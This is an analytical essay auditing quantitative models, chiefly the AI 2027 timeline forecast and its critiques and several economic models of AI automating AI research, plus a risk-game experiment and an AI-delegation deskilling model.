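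The two groups behaved almost identically. From the second round onwards, players made unsafe moves 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. Fernández Domingos and Han had stated in advance that they expected safer play in the 90% group, so their prediction clearly failed. They had also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

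Players in the 10% group were unsafe 64.0% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in either other group. But there is only weak evidence that the lower risk caused this. Fernández Domingos and Han added and recruited this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Their significance test also assumes that the two players in a pair are independent, although they react to each other. The corrected p-value is just under 0.05, and a correlation of 0.3 within pairs would raise it to about 0.1. In regressions that allow for such correlation, the differences between groups were not significant.

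The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. If the opponent had just made an unsafe move, the odds that a player would do the same were 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But the estimate depends on the regression used. For players who had just been safe themselves, the odds ratio is 1.9 in the main regression and 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the preregistered one. The preregistered regression lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking. Since partners were matched at random, that level may result from players copying each other, so 1.3 is probably too low.

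The claim in the article's title has less support. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third (p = 0.048), but this effect was no longer significant when the regression left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate had the opposite sign, with players who were ahead more likely to make another unsafe move. All these findings are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as causal.

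### Rebuilding the strategies from behaviour

Many participants started with an unsafe move and then responded to their opponent, which none of the original three strategies does. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a fourth strategy that starts unsafe and then copies the opponent's previous move. They calculated the average payoff for every pairing of the four strategies and used the results in a new model of imitation.

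If neither player's strategy is conditional, the mean number of rounds is enough to calculate the average payoff. A player earns the same amount in every round, the same player wins (or both tie) however long the race lasts, and each player's share of unsafe moves is always 0 or 1. The total payoff is therefore a fixed amount plus a constant times the number of rounds, so its average equals its value at the mean number of rounds.

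Conditional strategies can break this rule. Suppose a copier who starts safe meets one who starts unsafe. They swap moves every round, so they are level after an even number of rounds. After an odd number, the one who started unsafe is half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. The mean length is nine rounds, so a calculation using the mean would give that player all 100 units every time, before accounting for setbacks. But the race ends after an odd number of rounds only 56% of the time, so the player's average prize is 78 units.

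The risk of a setback can also depend on the length of the race. The copier who starts unsafe makes only one unsafe move against a player who is always safe. That is 11% of the copier's moves in a nine-round race, but the share averages 13% over races of random length.

Fernández Domingos and Han handled this by simulating 10,000 races for each pairing that included a conditional strategy. For the two copiers, the sampling error is well under one unit. Simulation could also have been avoided, because the moves follow fixed rules once a race's length is known. Adding up the payoff for each possible length, weighted by its probability, gives the exact average.

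In the new model, players try other strategies too often for the shortcut of considering only populations in which everyone uses the same strategy. The calculation has to cover all 176,851 possible mixtures of four strategies among 100 players. When payoffs strongly influence imitation, the model predicts that "always unsafe" will dominate at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier who starts unsafe at 60%, and the copier who starts safe at 90%. The behaviour of real players differed much less between the groups.

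The model fit the data best with β = 0.01 and a 5% chance of switching strategy at random. With β this small, a player who earns 50 units less than another copies that player only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if β were zero. This much noise makes the predictions for all three groups more similar.

Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strategies after seeing how the first participants behaved, so a rough match with the two original groups is weak evidence for the model. The 10% group was a better test, because the updated model predicted a clearer difference at lower risk before they recruited that group. The result was in the predicted direction, but it is hard to attribute to risk alone because they recruited this group later.

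### When an average person stands in for many

Averaging over people can also mislead a model of AI adoption. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint from March 2026, ask when people who hand tasks to AI lose the ability to do them. They describe a person's capability *H* and the share of tasks delegated *D*, both between 0 and 1, with two equations:

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

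d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

Here β is the rate of forgetting. People learn at rate α by practising, and ε lets them relearn slowly from nothing. They delegate more when the AI's capability *K* exceeds their own, at a rate set by γ, and when others delegate more, at a rate set by δ. *D̄* is the population's average delegation.

For *K* below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes, in which people either keep all their capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose their capability. The averaged version uses one *H* and one *D* for everybody, while an agent-based version gives each of 100 people their own *H* and *D* and adds random variation.

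Park and colleagues report that the averaged equations produced 46–152% more capability loss than the agent-based version. They attribute the difference to people who adopt AI slowly, keep their skills, and so raise the population's average capability. For example, if 60 people out of 100 end up fully dependent and 40 keep all their skills, the average loss is 60%. The average person in the equations has to end up in one state or the other. If that person becomes dependent, the predicted loss is 100%, or 67% more.

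Averaging understates the loss if the average person stays capable while some people become dependent, so the averaged version isn't necessarily a worst-case bound, although Park and colleagues call it one. Something like this happens in their results. In the agent-based version, capability collapses when *K* reaches about 0.85, and at 0.90 only 0.16 of it remains. In the averaged version, the capable state survives until *K* reaches 1. They explain that random variation pushes individuals into dependence earlier. The starting points may also contribute, because the simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8, whereas the averaged equations stayed in the capable state when started at 0.95.

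Nobody has tested either version's predicted collapse on people. Park and colleagues fit the capability equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation, and it closely matched 102 scores. But they took delegation from the data instead of predicting it. The tipping point arises from capability and delegation affecting each other, so a good fit to the capability equation alone provides little evidence about it.

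They describe the threshold as a hypothesis that still needs long-term studies. These studies would have to vary people's access to AI, measure their unaided skills over time, and then withdraw the AI to see whether lost skills return.

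## The AI 2027 timeline model: auditing a forecasting simulation

No experiment can show when AI systems will take over programming, so forecasters use simulations, though nobody knows the right answer yet. One such simulation accompanied *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The story describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027, and almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The group also published the code for the model behind the story's dates, which let outsiders examine it in detail.

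### What the model forecasts

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has human research engineers. Each copy would do the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, though it wouldn't have to decide what to research. The forecast assumes that no catastrophe happens and that neither governments nor companies slow AI down.

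The simpler method in the AI 2027 timeline model extends the trend in METR's time horizons at 80% success. It starts at 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9). Each forecaster then guesses the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten working years, which is about 16 doublings away, and Jurkovic chose one and a half working months, which is 10 doublings away. The simulation adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. It also speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research. The simulation runs thousands of times, drawing most inputs at random from the forecasters' ranges.

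The other method, which Lifland prefers, begins with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds time for further gaps, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. The program draws the sizes of these gaps with a positive correlation.

The results depend heavily on who supplies the inputs. For the gaps that follow the time-horizon step, Jurkovic's median estimates add up to about 17 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland's to 25, and those of the forecasting company FutureSearch to 62. Their median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027, 2028 and 2032, respectively. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* endorses the method, so the five-year spread comes from differences in the input estimates.

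### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth in the time horizon, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic gave the same three cases 50%, 40% and 10%. In the faster, "superexponential" case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.65.

In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned this rule into an equation and tested the code against it. He is a computational physicist who writes under that name. If *T*₀ is the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, then *n* doublings take

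*t* = *T*₀(1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(*n*−1)) = *T*₀(1 − (1 − α)^*n*)/α

Solving for *n* and substituting it into *H* = *H*₀ × 2^*n*, where *H*₀ is the starting horizon, gives

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀(1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

For α = 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracketed term approaches zero. The term reaches zero at *t* = *T*₀/α, or 45 months.

The table compares this curve with the plain exponential, leaving out any help that AI gives to research.

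| Months from the start | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 44 | 219 hours | 19 billion hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The accelerating and exponential curves are hard to tell apart after a year, but after three years they differ by a factor of about 150. The accelerating curve reaches Lifland's ten working years after 37 months, and the exponential curve reaches it after 73.

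Beyond 45 months, the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372*i*. This causes no problem in the simulation, which stops extending the curve once the horizon reaches the forecaster's threshold.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The starting horizon does not appear in *T*₀/α, so the curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting value. A Reddit user had already run the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

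Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds nearly 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the exponential curve. On the accelerating curve, they delay reaching Lifland's threshold by only eight months, from 37 months to 45.

AI Futures Project's full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable. On this view, a much weaker system is at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. Under the 10% rule, the doubling time at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be about 16 years, and the horizon would take about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

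That is a reasonable answer, but the code then treats two inputs as independent when the theory links them. I would call this a modelling fault. It did not affect the published dates, because every run started at 15 minutes.

The test also shows how much the accelerating case depends on the doubling time and α, both of which are poorly known. Varying the doubling time across its 80% interval, from 2.5 to 9 months, moves the point of infinity from 25 months to 90. An α of 5% would put it at 90 months, and an α of 15% at 30. The April version fixed α at 10% in every run. Lifland added uncertainty about α in May, and the median moved by only a month, but a range centred on much the same value mostly widens the spread of dates rather than shifting the median.

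### Running the model backwards

The most productive test was a backcast. In the published code, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by a factor *m*, which grows with the fraction *x* of the path to a superhuman coder that is complete:

*m*(*x*) = *m*₀(*m*₁/*m*₀)^*x*

Here *m*₀ is the present factor, about 1.1, and *m*₁ is the factor once superhuman coders exist, with a median of 5.5 for Jurkovic and 8.5 for Lifland. The code then averages *m* with 1, because half of AI progress comes from more computing power, and the code assumes AI does not speed up that half.

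Nothing in the equation is specific to 2025, so titotal ran the program back to 2022 with a negative time step, using Jurkovic's median inputs. The overall speed fell to about 0.6. Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

According to titotal, the backcast implies that AI progress is 66% faster now than in 2022. His rounded figures for the overall speed, 1.1 now and 0.6 then, give 83%. The 66% may come from the unrounded values, which I calculate to be about 1.05 now and 0.63 in early 2022.

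Both percentages understate the conflict, because Jurkovic's estimate covered only algorithmic progress. With the same median inputs, the equation gives an *m* of roughly 0.26 to 0.38 for early 2022, which implies that AI would have made algorithmic research three to four times as fast over about three years.

titotal blamed the equation. To keep it, with a factor of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, he calculated that the factor for superhuman coders would have to be just 1.17. The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a coding error instead. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain, *m* − 1, and then add 1 back:

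*m*(*x*) = 1 + (*m*₀ − 1)((*m*₁ − 1)/(*m*₀ − 1))^*x*

Halfway from 1.1 to 8.5, the corrected formula gives a factor of 1.87, while the published code gave 3.06. The corrected factor can't fall below 1 and is 1.1 in 2025, so it rises by at most 10% between any past date and 2025, which is compatible with Jurkovic's estimate. The correction moved Lifland's median nine months later.

The code did match its description, though. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that the rate of progress rises exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate, so checking the program against the text would not have revealed an error. The code was wrong only if Lifland had intended a different formula, and nobody had written that intention down. The AI Futures Project concedes that the text was too imprecise to prove the intention, but points out that the code stored these inputs as the factor minus one, which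 would be strange if Lifland had wanted the formula the code used.

Correcting the error also changed the backcast of the time horizons. The accelerating curve, which had missed the historical data badly, now fits well, while the exponential fits the three oldest points worse than before. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the good fit to luck, since it had run no backcast before publication, and says it would have found the error if it had.

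I put more weight on the failed backcast than on the repaired one, because a large mismatch means that something is wrong, while many curves can match eleven noisy points. There are no measurements of research speed to match, so the AI Futures Project compared the corrected factor with an average of six people's estimates, including Lifland's.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted a larger correction. The original model understated diminishing returns to software research, and fixing this in May 2025 added 13 months to the median of the time-horizon method. All the corrections together moved Lifland's median for that method from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 months after publication to 55. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

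The AI Futures Project considers 30% enough to support its main conclusion, that 2027 was a plausible year. I think that's fair. But the model's central estimate can move by more than two years in this way, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

### Why later doublings might be easier

Correcting the code does not settle whether horizon growth accelerates by itself. The AI Futures Project now thinks it should have given the accelerating case a probability above 45%.

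Its main argument is that growth in the 80% horizon must become faster than exponential at some point if AI systems are eventually to do every coding task that people can, of any length, at least 80% of the time. Their 80% horizon would then be infinite, and exponential growth can't reach infinity in finite time.

titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable, since it would literally mean a task that takes a person forever. The AI Futures Project replies that the horizon measures only how long people need. An infinite horizon then means matching people at every length, which doesn't require solving arbitrarily hard problems.

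I find that reply convincing, but it establishes only where the curve ends. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then, and the AI Futures Project grants that this is conceivable. The argument gives little reason to think that the doubling from 30 minutes to an hour is already easier than the one before it.

To make infinite horizons more plausible, Lifland imagines human programmers sped up 100-fold, so that each can make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed. If the attempts are independent and the programmer can recognise a success, a 1.6% chance of success per attempt gives an 80% chance overall. But the attempts may not be independent, since a programmer who lacks the crucial idea may fail all 100.

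The other argument is that success at very short tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, while success at very long ones depends on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so an AI system that acquires them should improve at many lengths at once. titotal suspects the opposite holds for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects.

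Lifland tried to quantify his intuition without looking at what the numbers implied for the model. His comparison of the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks implied that each doubling takes about 93% as much progress as the one before. Comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied about 70%. Applied from the start, the first figure would make the horizon infinite after 64 months and the second after 15. He concludes that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but he has not found a better formula that is equally simple.

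The AI Futures Project dropped one of its original arguments. Companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and Lifland and Jurkovic had treated this as evidence that progress was accelerating. As titotal noticed, shorter delays make progress look faster than it was, so correcting for them would weaken the case for acceleration.

### Two curves through the same points

Past data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted the accelerating curve to METR's measurements, without any speed-up from AI research, and got a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.3855 years and an α of 8.38%. He then fitted a curve of his own, in which the number of doublings grows with the square of time:

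*H*(*t*) = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17*t* + 0.1*t*²)

with *t* in years. From 2019 to 2025 these two curves never differ by more than about 15%, which is tiny next to the errors in METR's human timings. Yet the first becomes infinite before 2030, when the second has reached only a few months.

He also drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible argument about which data points to trust. The table shows when each curve reaches the two forecasters' thresholds.

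| Story | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's slowly accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
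| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The top two rows now look much too fast. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, far below Jurkovic's threshold of about 250 working hours.

I think the disagreement among the rest reflects the limits of what any model can extract from so few measurements, rather than a fault in the code or its description. It becomes a modelling fault only if the forecast understates that disagreement. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the audit and agrees that the measurements are weak evidence both for and against acceleration. It gives more weight to the conceptual arguments.

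### A fit that the code did not use

Lifland and Jurkovic describe their preferred method as fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the best AI scores on RE-Bench. Their target is a score of 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could achieve, and the curve reaches it in 2026.

titotal searched the code and found no trace of this fit. The simulation draws the date from a range that each forecaster entered by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The 80% range from the fit ran from early 2026 to early 2027.

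This was a fault in the description. The AI Futures Project replied that the text gave both forecasters' ranges and a reason for departing from the fit, and titotal withdrew his claim that the ranges were missing. The project accepted that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the fit only informed the ranges.

The stated reason for adjusting was that the fit slightly overestimated the rate of progress, because no AI system had set a new record in early 2025. That would justify a later date, such as Lifland's median of late 2026. But Jurkovic's median was around the start of 2026, earlier than the middle of the fit's range, so this reason can't explain it.

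Fitting a logistic curve also requires estimating its ceiling, which is hard to do while scores are still climbing. When titotal estimated it from the data, he got a value close to the best score AI had already achieved, about 0.6. He doesn't believe the ceiling is that low, and about a tenth of human attempts score above 1.2. Lifland and Jurkovic instead assumed a ceiling of around 2.0 and reported that moving it by 0.25 changed the date by only about half a year. But every ceiling in that range is above the target of 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 AI would never reach the target.

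The AI Futures Project defends its choice of ceiling, for which it drew on METR's estimates of the best achievable scores. It admits that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, blames time pressure, and left the step out of its later model.

The graph that most readers saw did not come from the simulation either. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The graph left out METR's two oldest data points and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Months after the audit, the AI Futures Project also found a coding error in the graph, which applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of the horizon itself.

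Two of the story's authors had meanwhile pointed to new AI models that seemed to follow the graph. The AI Futures Project apologised for the error but argues that it had understated its case, because the graph ran above the simulation's central path for 2025 and the same results would have looked better against the simulation itself.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

titotal's deepest objection is to how people use the forecast. He doesn't mind rough models as an intellectual exercise, but he has seen people base life decisions on this one, and he recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

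*The practical value of flawed models*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts his technical criticisms but disputes this conclusion. It argues that someone who ignores the forecast is still betting on a model, usually an unstated one in which staying in their current job is the right move. In AI policy, there may be no robust plan, because the best way to prepare for AI that arrives in three years is so different from the best way to prepare for AI that arrives in thirty.

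The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument about law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. A student who refuses to estimate when AI will transform legal work, and enrols anyway, has in effect assumed that this won't happen soon.

I agree with both that people can't avoid the question. That is a reason for making estimates explicit, but it doesn't show that a simulation improves them. The two forecasters' median thresholds for a superhuman coder are judgements, and they differ by a factor of 80. The simulation usefully works out what such judgements imply together, but it can't make them more reliable.

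The clearest benefit of writing the model down was that others could audit it. titotal found a nine-month error by running the program backwards, which would have been impossible with an intuitive forecast. The AI Futures Project paid him and Johnson $500 each.

### Grading the story against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the story's numbers for 2025 with what happened and concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group revised the figure to about 75% in July 2026.

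Some of the shortfall arose because the group revised its estimates of the past. One low component, at 17%, measured how much AI speeds up research. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that it was low mostly because the group had changed its mind about the absolute size of the speed-up. The story's figure for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down. The group says this arguably makes the grade too harsh. AI companies' revenue was higher than the story predicted.

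The grade applies to the story, which follows a single path, while the simulation gives a probability for every date. The grade also covers things the simulation leaves out, such as revenue and company valuations.

The story's dates are earlier than the simulation's central path. One of its authors explains in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it depicts roughly the most likely year, and that the group's medians were somewhat later, but it was too late to push the whole story back a year. The most likely year and the median can differ widely when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's original time-horizon simulation, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027.

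In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If events moved at a steady 65% of the story's pace, it would arrive in early 2028, and at 75%, in late 2027. These estimates are crude because the story speeds up as it goes along. But both dates are well inside the simulation's original 80% interval of October 2025 to 2039, so events could lag well behind the story without contradicting the simulation.

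The time horizon is a more direct check. For February 2026, ten months after the simulation's start, its central inputs give an 80% horizon of 70 minutes on the exponential curve and 78 minutes on the accelerating one, not counting any speed-up from AI research. Opus 4.6 came out that month, and its measured horizon is close to both.

The match is partly luck. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, and other reasonable ways of fitting its data can double an 80% horizon. The starting date also makes the forecast look better, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come out five weeks earlier. Between the two releases, the doubling time was about 5.1 months instead of 4.5, still well within the forecasters' interval.

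Opus 4.6 fits both curves, so it can't show whether growth is accelerating. The gap should be easier to see by April 2027, when the 80% horizon would be 10 hours on one curve and 38 hours on the other. But METR's current tasks can't reliably measure a 38-hour horizon, so telling the curves apart will probably require a new set of much longer tasks.

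## AI automating AI research: small models against detailed ones

The AI 2027 simulation used its forecasters' guesses for how much AI speeds up research. Other models derive the speed-up from an equation that links research effort to better software. These models range from Kwa's, which has 8 parameters, to a simulation that follows individual experiments. Nobody has yet seen AI do most of the work of AI research, so forecasters mostly check these models against one another.

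### How software improvement feeds on itself

Let *S* be software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each unit of computing power. If better algorithms reach the same result with half the computation, *S* has doubled. Most of the models use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general:

d*S*/d*t* = *R* × *S*^(1−β)

*R* is research input, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Dividing by *S* gives a growth rate of *R*/*S*^β. With β = 0.5 and fixed *R*, the growth rate halves by the time software is four times as efficient. Restoring the original rate would then require doubling *R*.

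Once AI does research, *R* rises with *S*. If *R* is proportional to *S*^α, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(α−β), and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−α) times as long as the one before. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes 7% less time. If the first takes six months, *S* becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 7% longer, and the eleventh takes twice as long as the first. The growth rate keeps rising only when α exceeds β, and in reality some physical limit would stop the rise.

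*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes much the same comparison using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. Growth is self-amplifying when the number is above 1. In the paper's minimal model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the number is above 1. The same is true of the equation above, because multiplying *R* by a constant doesn't change α or β.

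Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break the feedback loop into links. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems produce better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities of all the links gives the strength of the loop.

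A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up software growth. If developers keep adding staff and chips, so that *R* grows at a rate *g* for reasons outside the loop, the growth rate of software settles at *g*/(β − α). With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, this rate is 10*g*, compared with 2*g* if AI gave no help.

### Work that AI can't speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, limits how much partial automation can achieve. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast as people do, the whole job speeds up by

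1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Automating 90% of the work at ten times human speed makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast, because automating a fraction *f* of the work can speed up the job by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*).

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so a model has to say how far extra labour can make up for scarce chips. The simplest choice is a Cobb-Douglas function:

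*R* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*)

*L* is labour, *C* is compute and *a* is labour's share. A 1% increase in labour always raises output by *a*%, however scarce compute is. The more general CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") allows for bottlenecks:

*R* = (*aL*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches zero, the production function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and even unlimited labour can't raise output beyond a ceiling set by compute. Economists often quote σ = 1/(1 − ρ) instead, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and below 1 for complements.

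The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows, compute stays fixed and each has a share of one half.

| Labour multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.15 | CES, ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.8 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 | 1.41 |
| No limit | No limit | 102 | 1.41 |

The choice between Cobb-Douglas and ρ = −0.15 hardly matters for a tenfold increase in labour, but for a thousandfold increase it changes the answer by more than a factor of two. It is hard to distinguish the two using data from the past few years, when AI added little labour.

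### The detailed models

Much of this work started from Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model. It splits software and hardware research into many tasks and forecasts how much effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to automate them. It also includes rising spending on chips. With Davidson's settings, the model put human-level AI at around 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating only its inputs with newer data on compute and algorithms moves that date about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

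Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the loop as part of a whole economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, and the resulting effective compute automates tasks. Automation raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Software follows the growth equation above, with research spending as the input. Software gains apply to every chip already in use, while hardware gains apply only to new ones.

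GATE also allows a system to make up for less training by using more computation on each task. Multiplying the computation per task by 100 can raise effective training compute tenfold, but this substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude. Investment is an output of the model, since a planner with perfect foresight chooses it to maximise the value of future consumption. Real companies don't have that foresight or that aim, though an optional add-on introduces uncertainty. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply of data and reduces algorithmic progress to one number.

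The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, leaves out the wider economy and describes how an AI company works in more detail. It treats coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, as separate abilities. In the model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and then improves itself without human help. In the median case, improvements in taste alone are not enough for runaway growth, because each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

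*Pseudocode for the model*, an unfinished draft, describes a simulation of individual experiments, with no overall growth equation. The program creates 10,000 possible experiments. For each one, it uses lognormal distributions to draw the efficiency gain and the weeks needed for design, programming, running and analysis. Ten research teams choose from this pool. A team with taste *T* looks at *T* experiments at random and runs the one with the most gain per week of staff time. On average, the best of *T* random options ranks above a fraction *T*/(*T* + 1) of the pool. Raising taste from 1 to 9 therefore moves a team's average choice from the 50th percentile to the 90th, and further increases add less and less.

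Each finished experiment raises effective compute, which speeds up design, programming and analysis according to a schedule set by the modeller. Computers still need time to run the experiments, so the model produces something like Amdahl's law without having it programmed in. Suppose an experiment takes five weeks of staff time and two weeks of running. A team that works on the next experiment while the last one runs finishes one every five weeks. If AI cuts staff time to nothing, the team can finish three every two weeks, because the program allows three to run at once. The speed-up is then 7.5-fold, as determined by the limit of three. According to the draft, this limit should probably rise over time but doesn't yet.

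The extra detail is therefore only as reliable as the schedule and the limit. The draft's constants are tuned so that a typical run without automation looks roughly right, but this does not test the part that involves AI.

### Kwa's model in full

Kwa set out to keep the main mechanism and drop the rest. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has two equations. With λ for the exponent on labour, they are

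d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^λ × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = 1/(1 + (*CS*/*E*)^(−*v*))

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automation multiplies their effective number by 1/(1 − *f*). Compute is raised to the power ζ, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. In the second equation, the automated share *f* follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, *CS*. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly *f* rises as effective compute grows.

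Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around:

| Input | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5 times a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (*f*) | 25–50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/*v*) | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of research, λ/(λ + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| Combined exponent, λ + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty of further progress (β) | 0.3–1 |
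| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029, then by a factor that falls from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058 |

The program draws each uncertain input from a triangular distribution, which is highest at one value and falls in a straight line to zero at both ends. The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in the note's summary but mid-2032 in its list of observations. Most runs reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact dates.

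A short calculation gets close to this result. The second equation implies that *f*/(1 − *f*) equals (*CS*/*E*)^*v*. Going from 37.5% automation to 99% raises this ratio from 0.6 to 99, which requires about two million times as much effective compute if 1/*v* is 2.85, the middle of its range. If effective compute kept growing at its starting rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), this would take 5.7 years and end in late 2031. Running both equations forward with every input at the middle of its range gives a later date, early 2033, because growth slows. The simulation's median lies between these two dates.

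More than half of that wait comes after AI has automated 90% of the work, which the same central path reaches in early 2029. Going from 90% to 99% takes almost four more years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the far end of the S-curve, where there is no data. Kwa chose this shape partly because it implies that, late in the process, each further step in capability automates a constant share of the remaining work.

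On the central path, this date also depends little on AI speeding up AI research, because most of the progress comes from growth in compute and staff. If automation's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level, 99% automation would arrive about nine months later than on the central path.

No draw can produce growth that sustains its own acceleration, because the feedback exponent α is always smaller than β. When *f* is close to 1, the labour term grows roughly as *S*^(λ*v*), so α is λ*v*. The ranges allow λ*v* to be at most 0.35/1.5, or 0.23, while β is at least 0.3. Kwa says that his model rules out self-sustaining acceleration unless the inputs accelerate, but this is partly due to the ranges he chose.

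### Does the date survive the simplification?

Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The two models differ in several ways:

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within research | weak substitutes for one another (ρ = −2) | can't replace one another |
| Automated tasks | somewhat faster than human work at first | never hold up the rest |
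| Full automation of coding | possible | approached but never reached |
| Labour and compute | CES, with a median ρ of −0.15 | Cobb-Douglas |
| Time horizon | helps set the capability AI needs | not used |
| Research taste | a separate skill | part of general research work |

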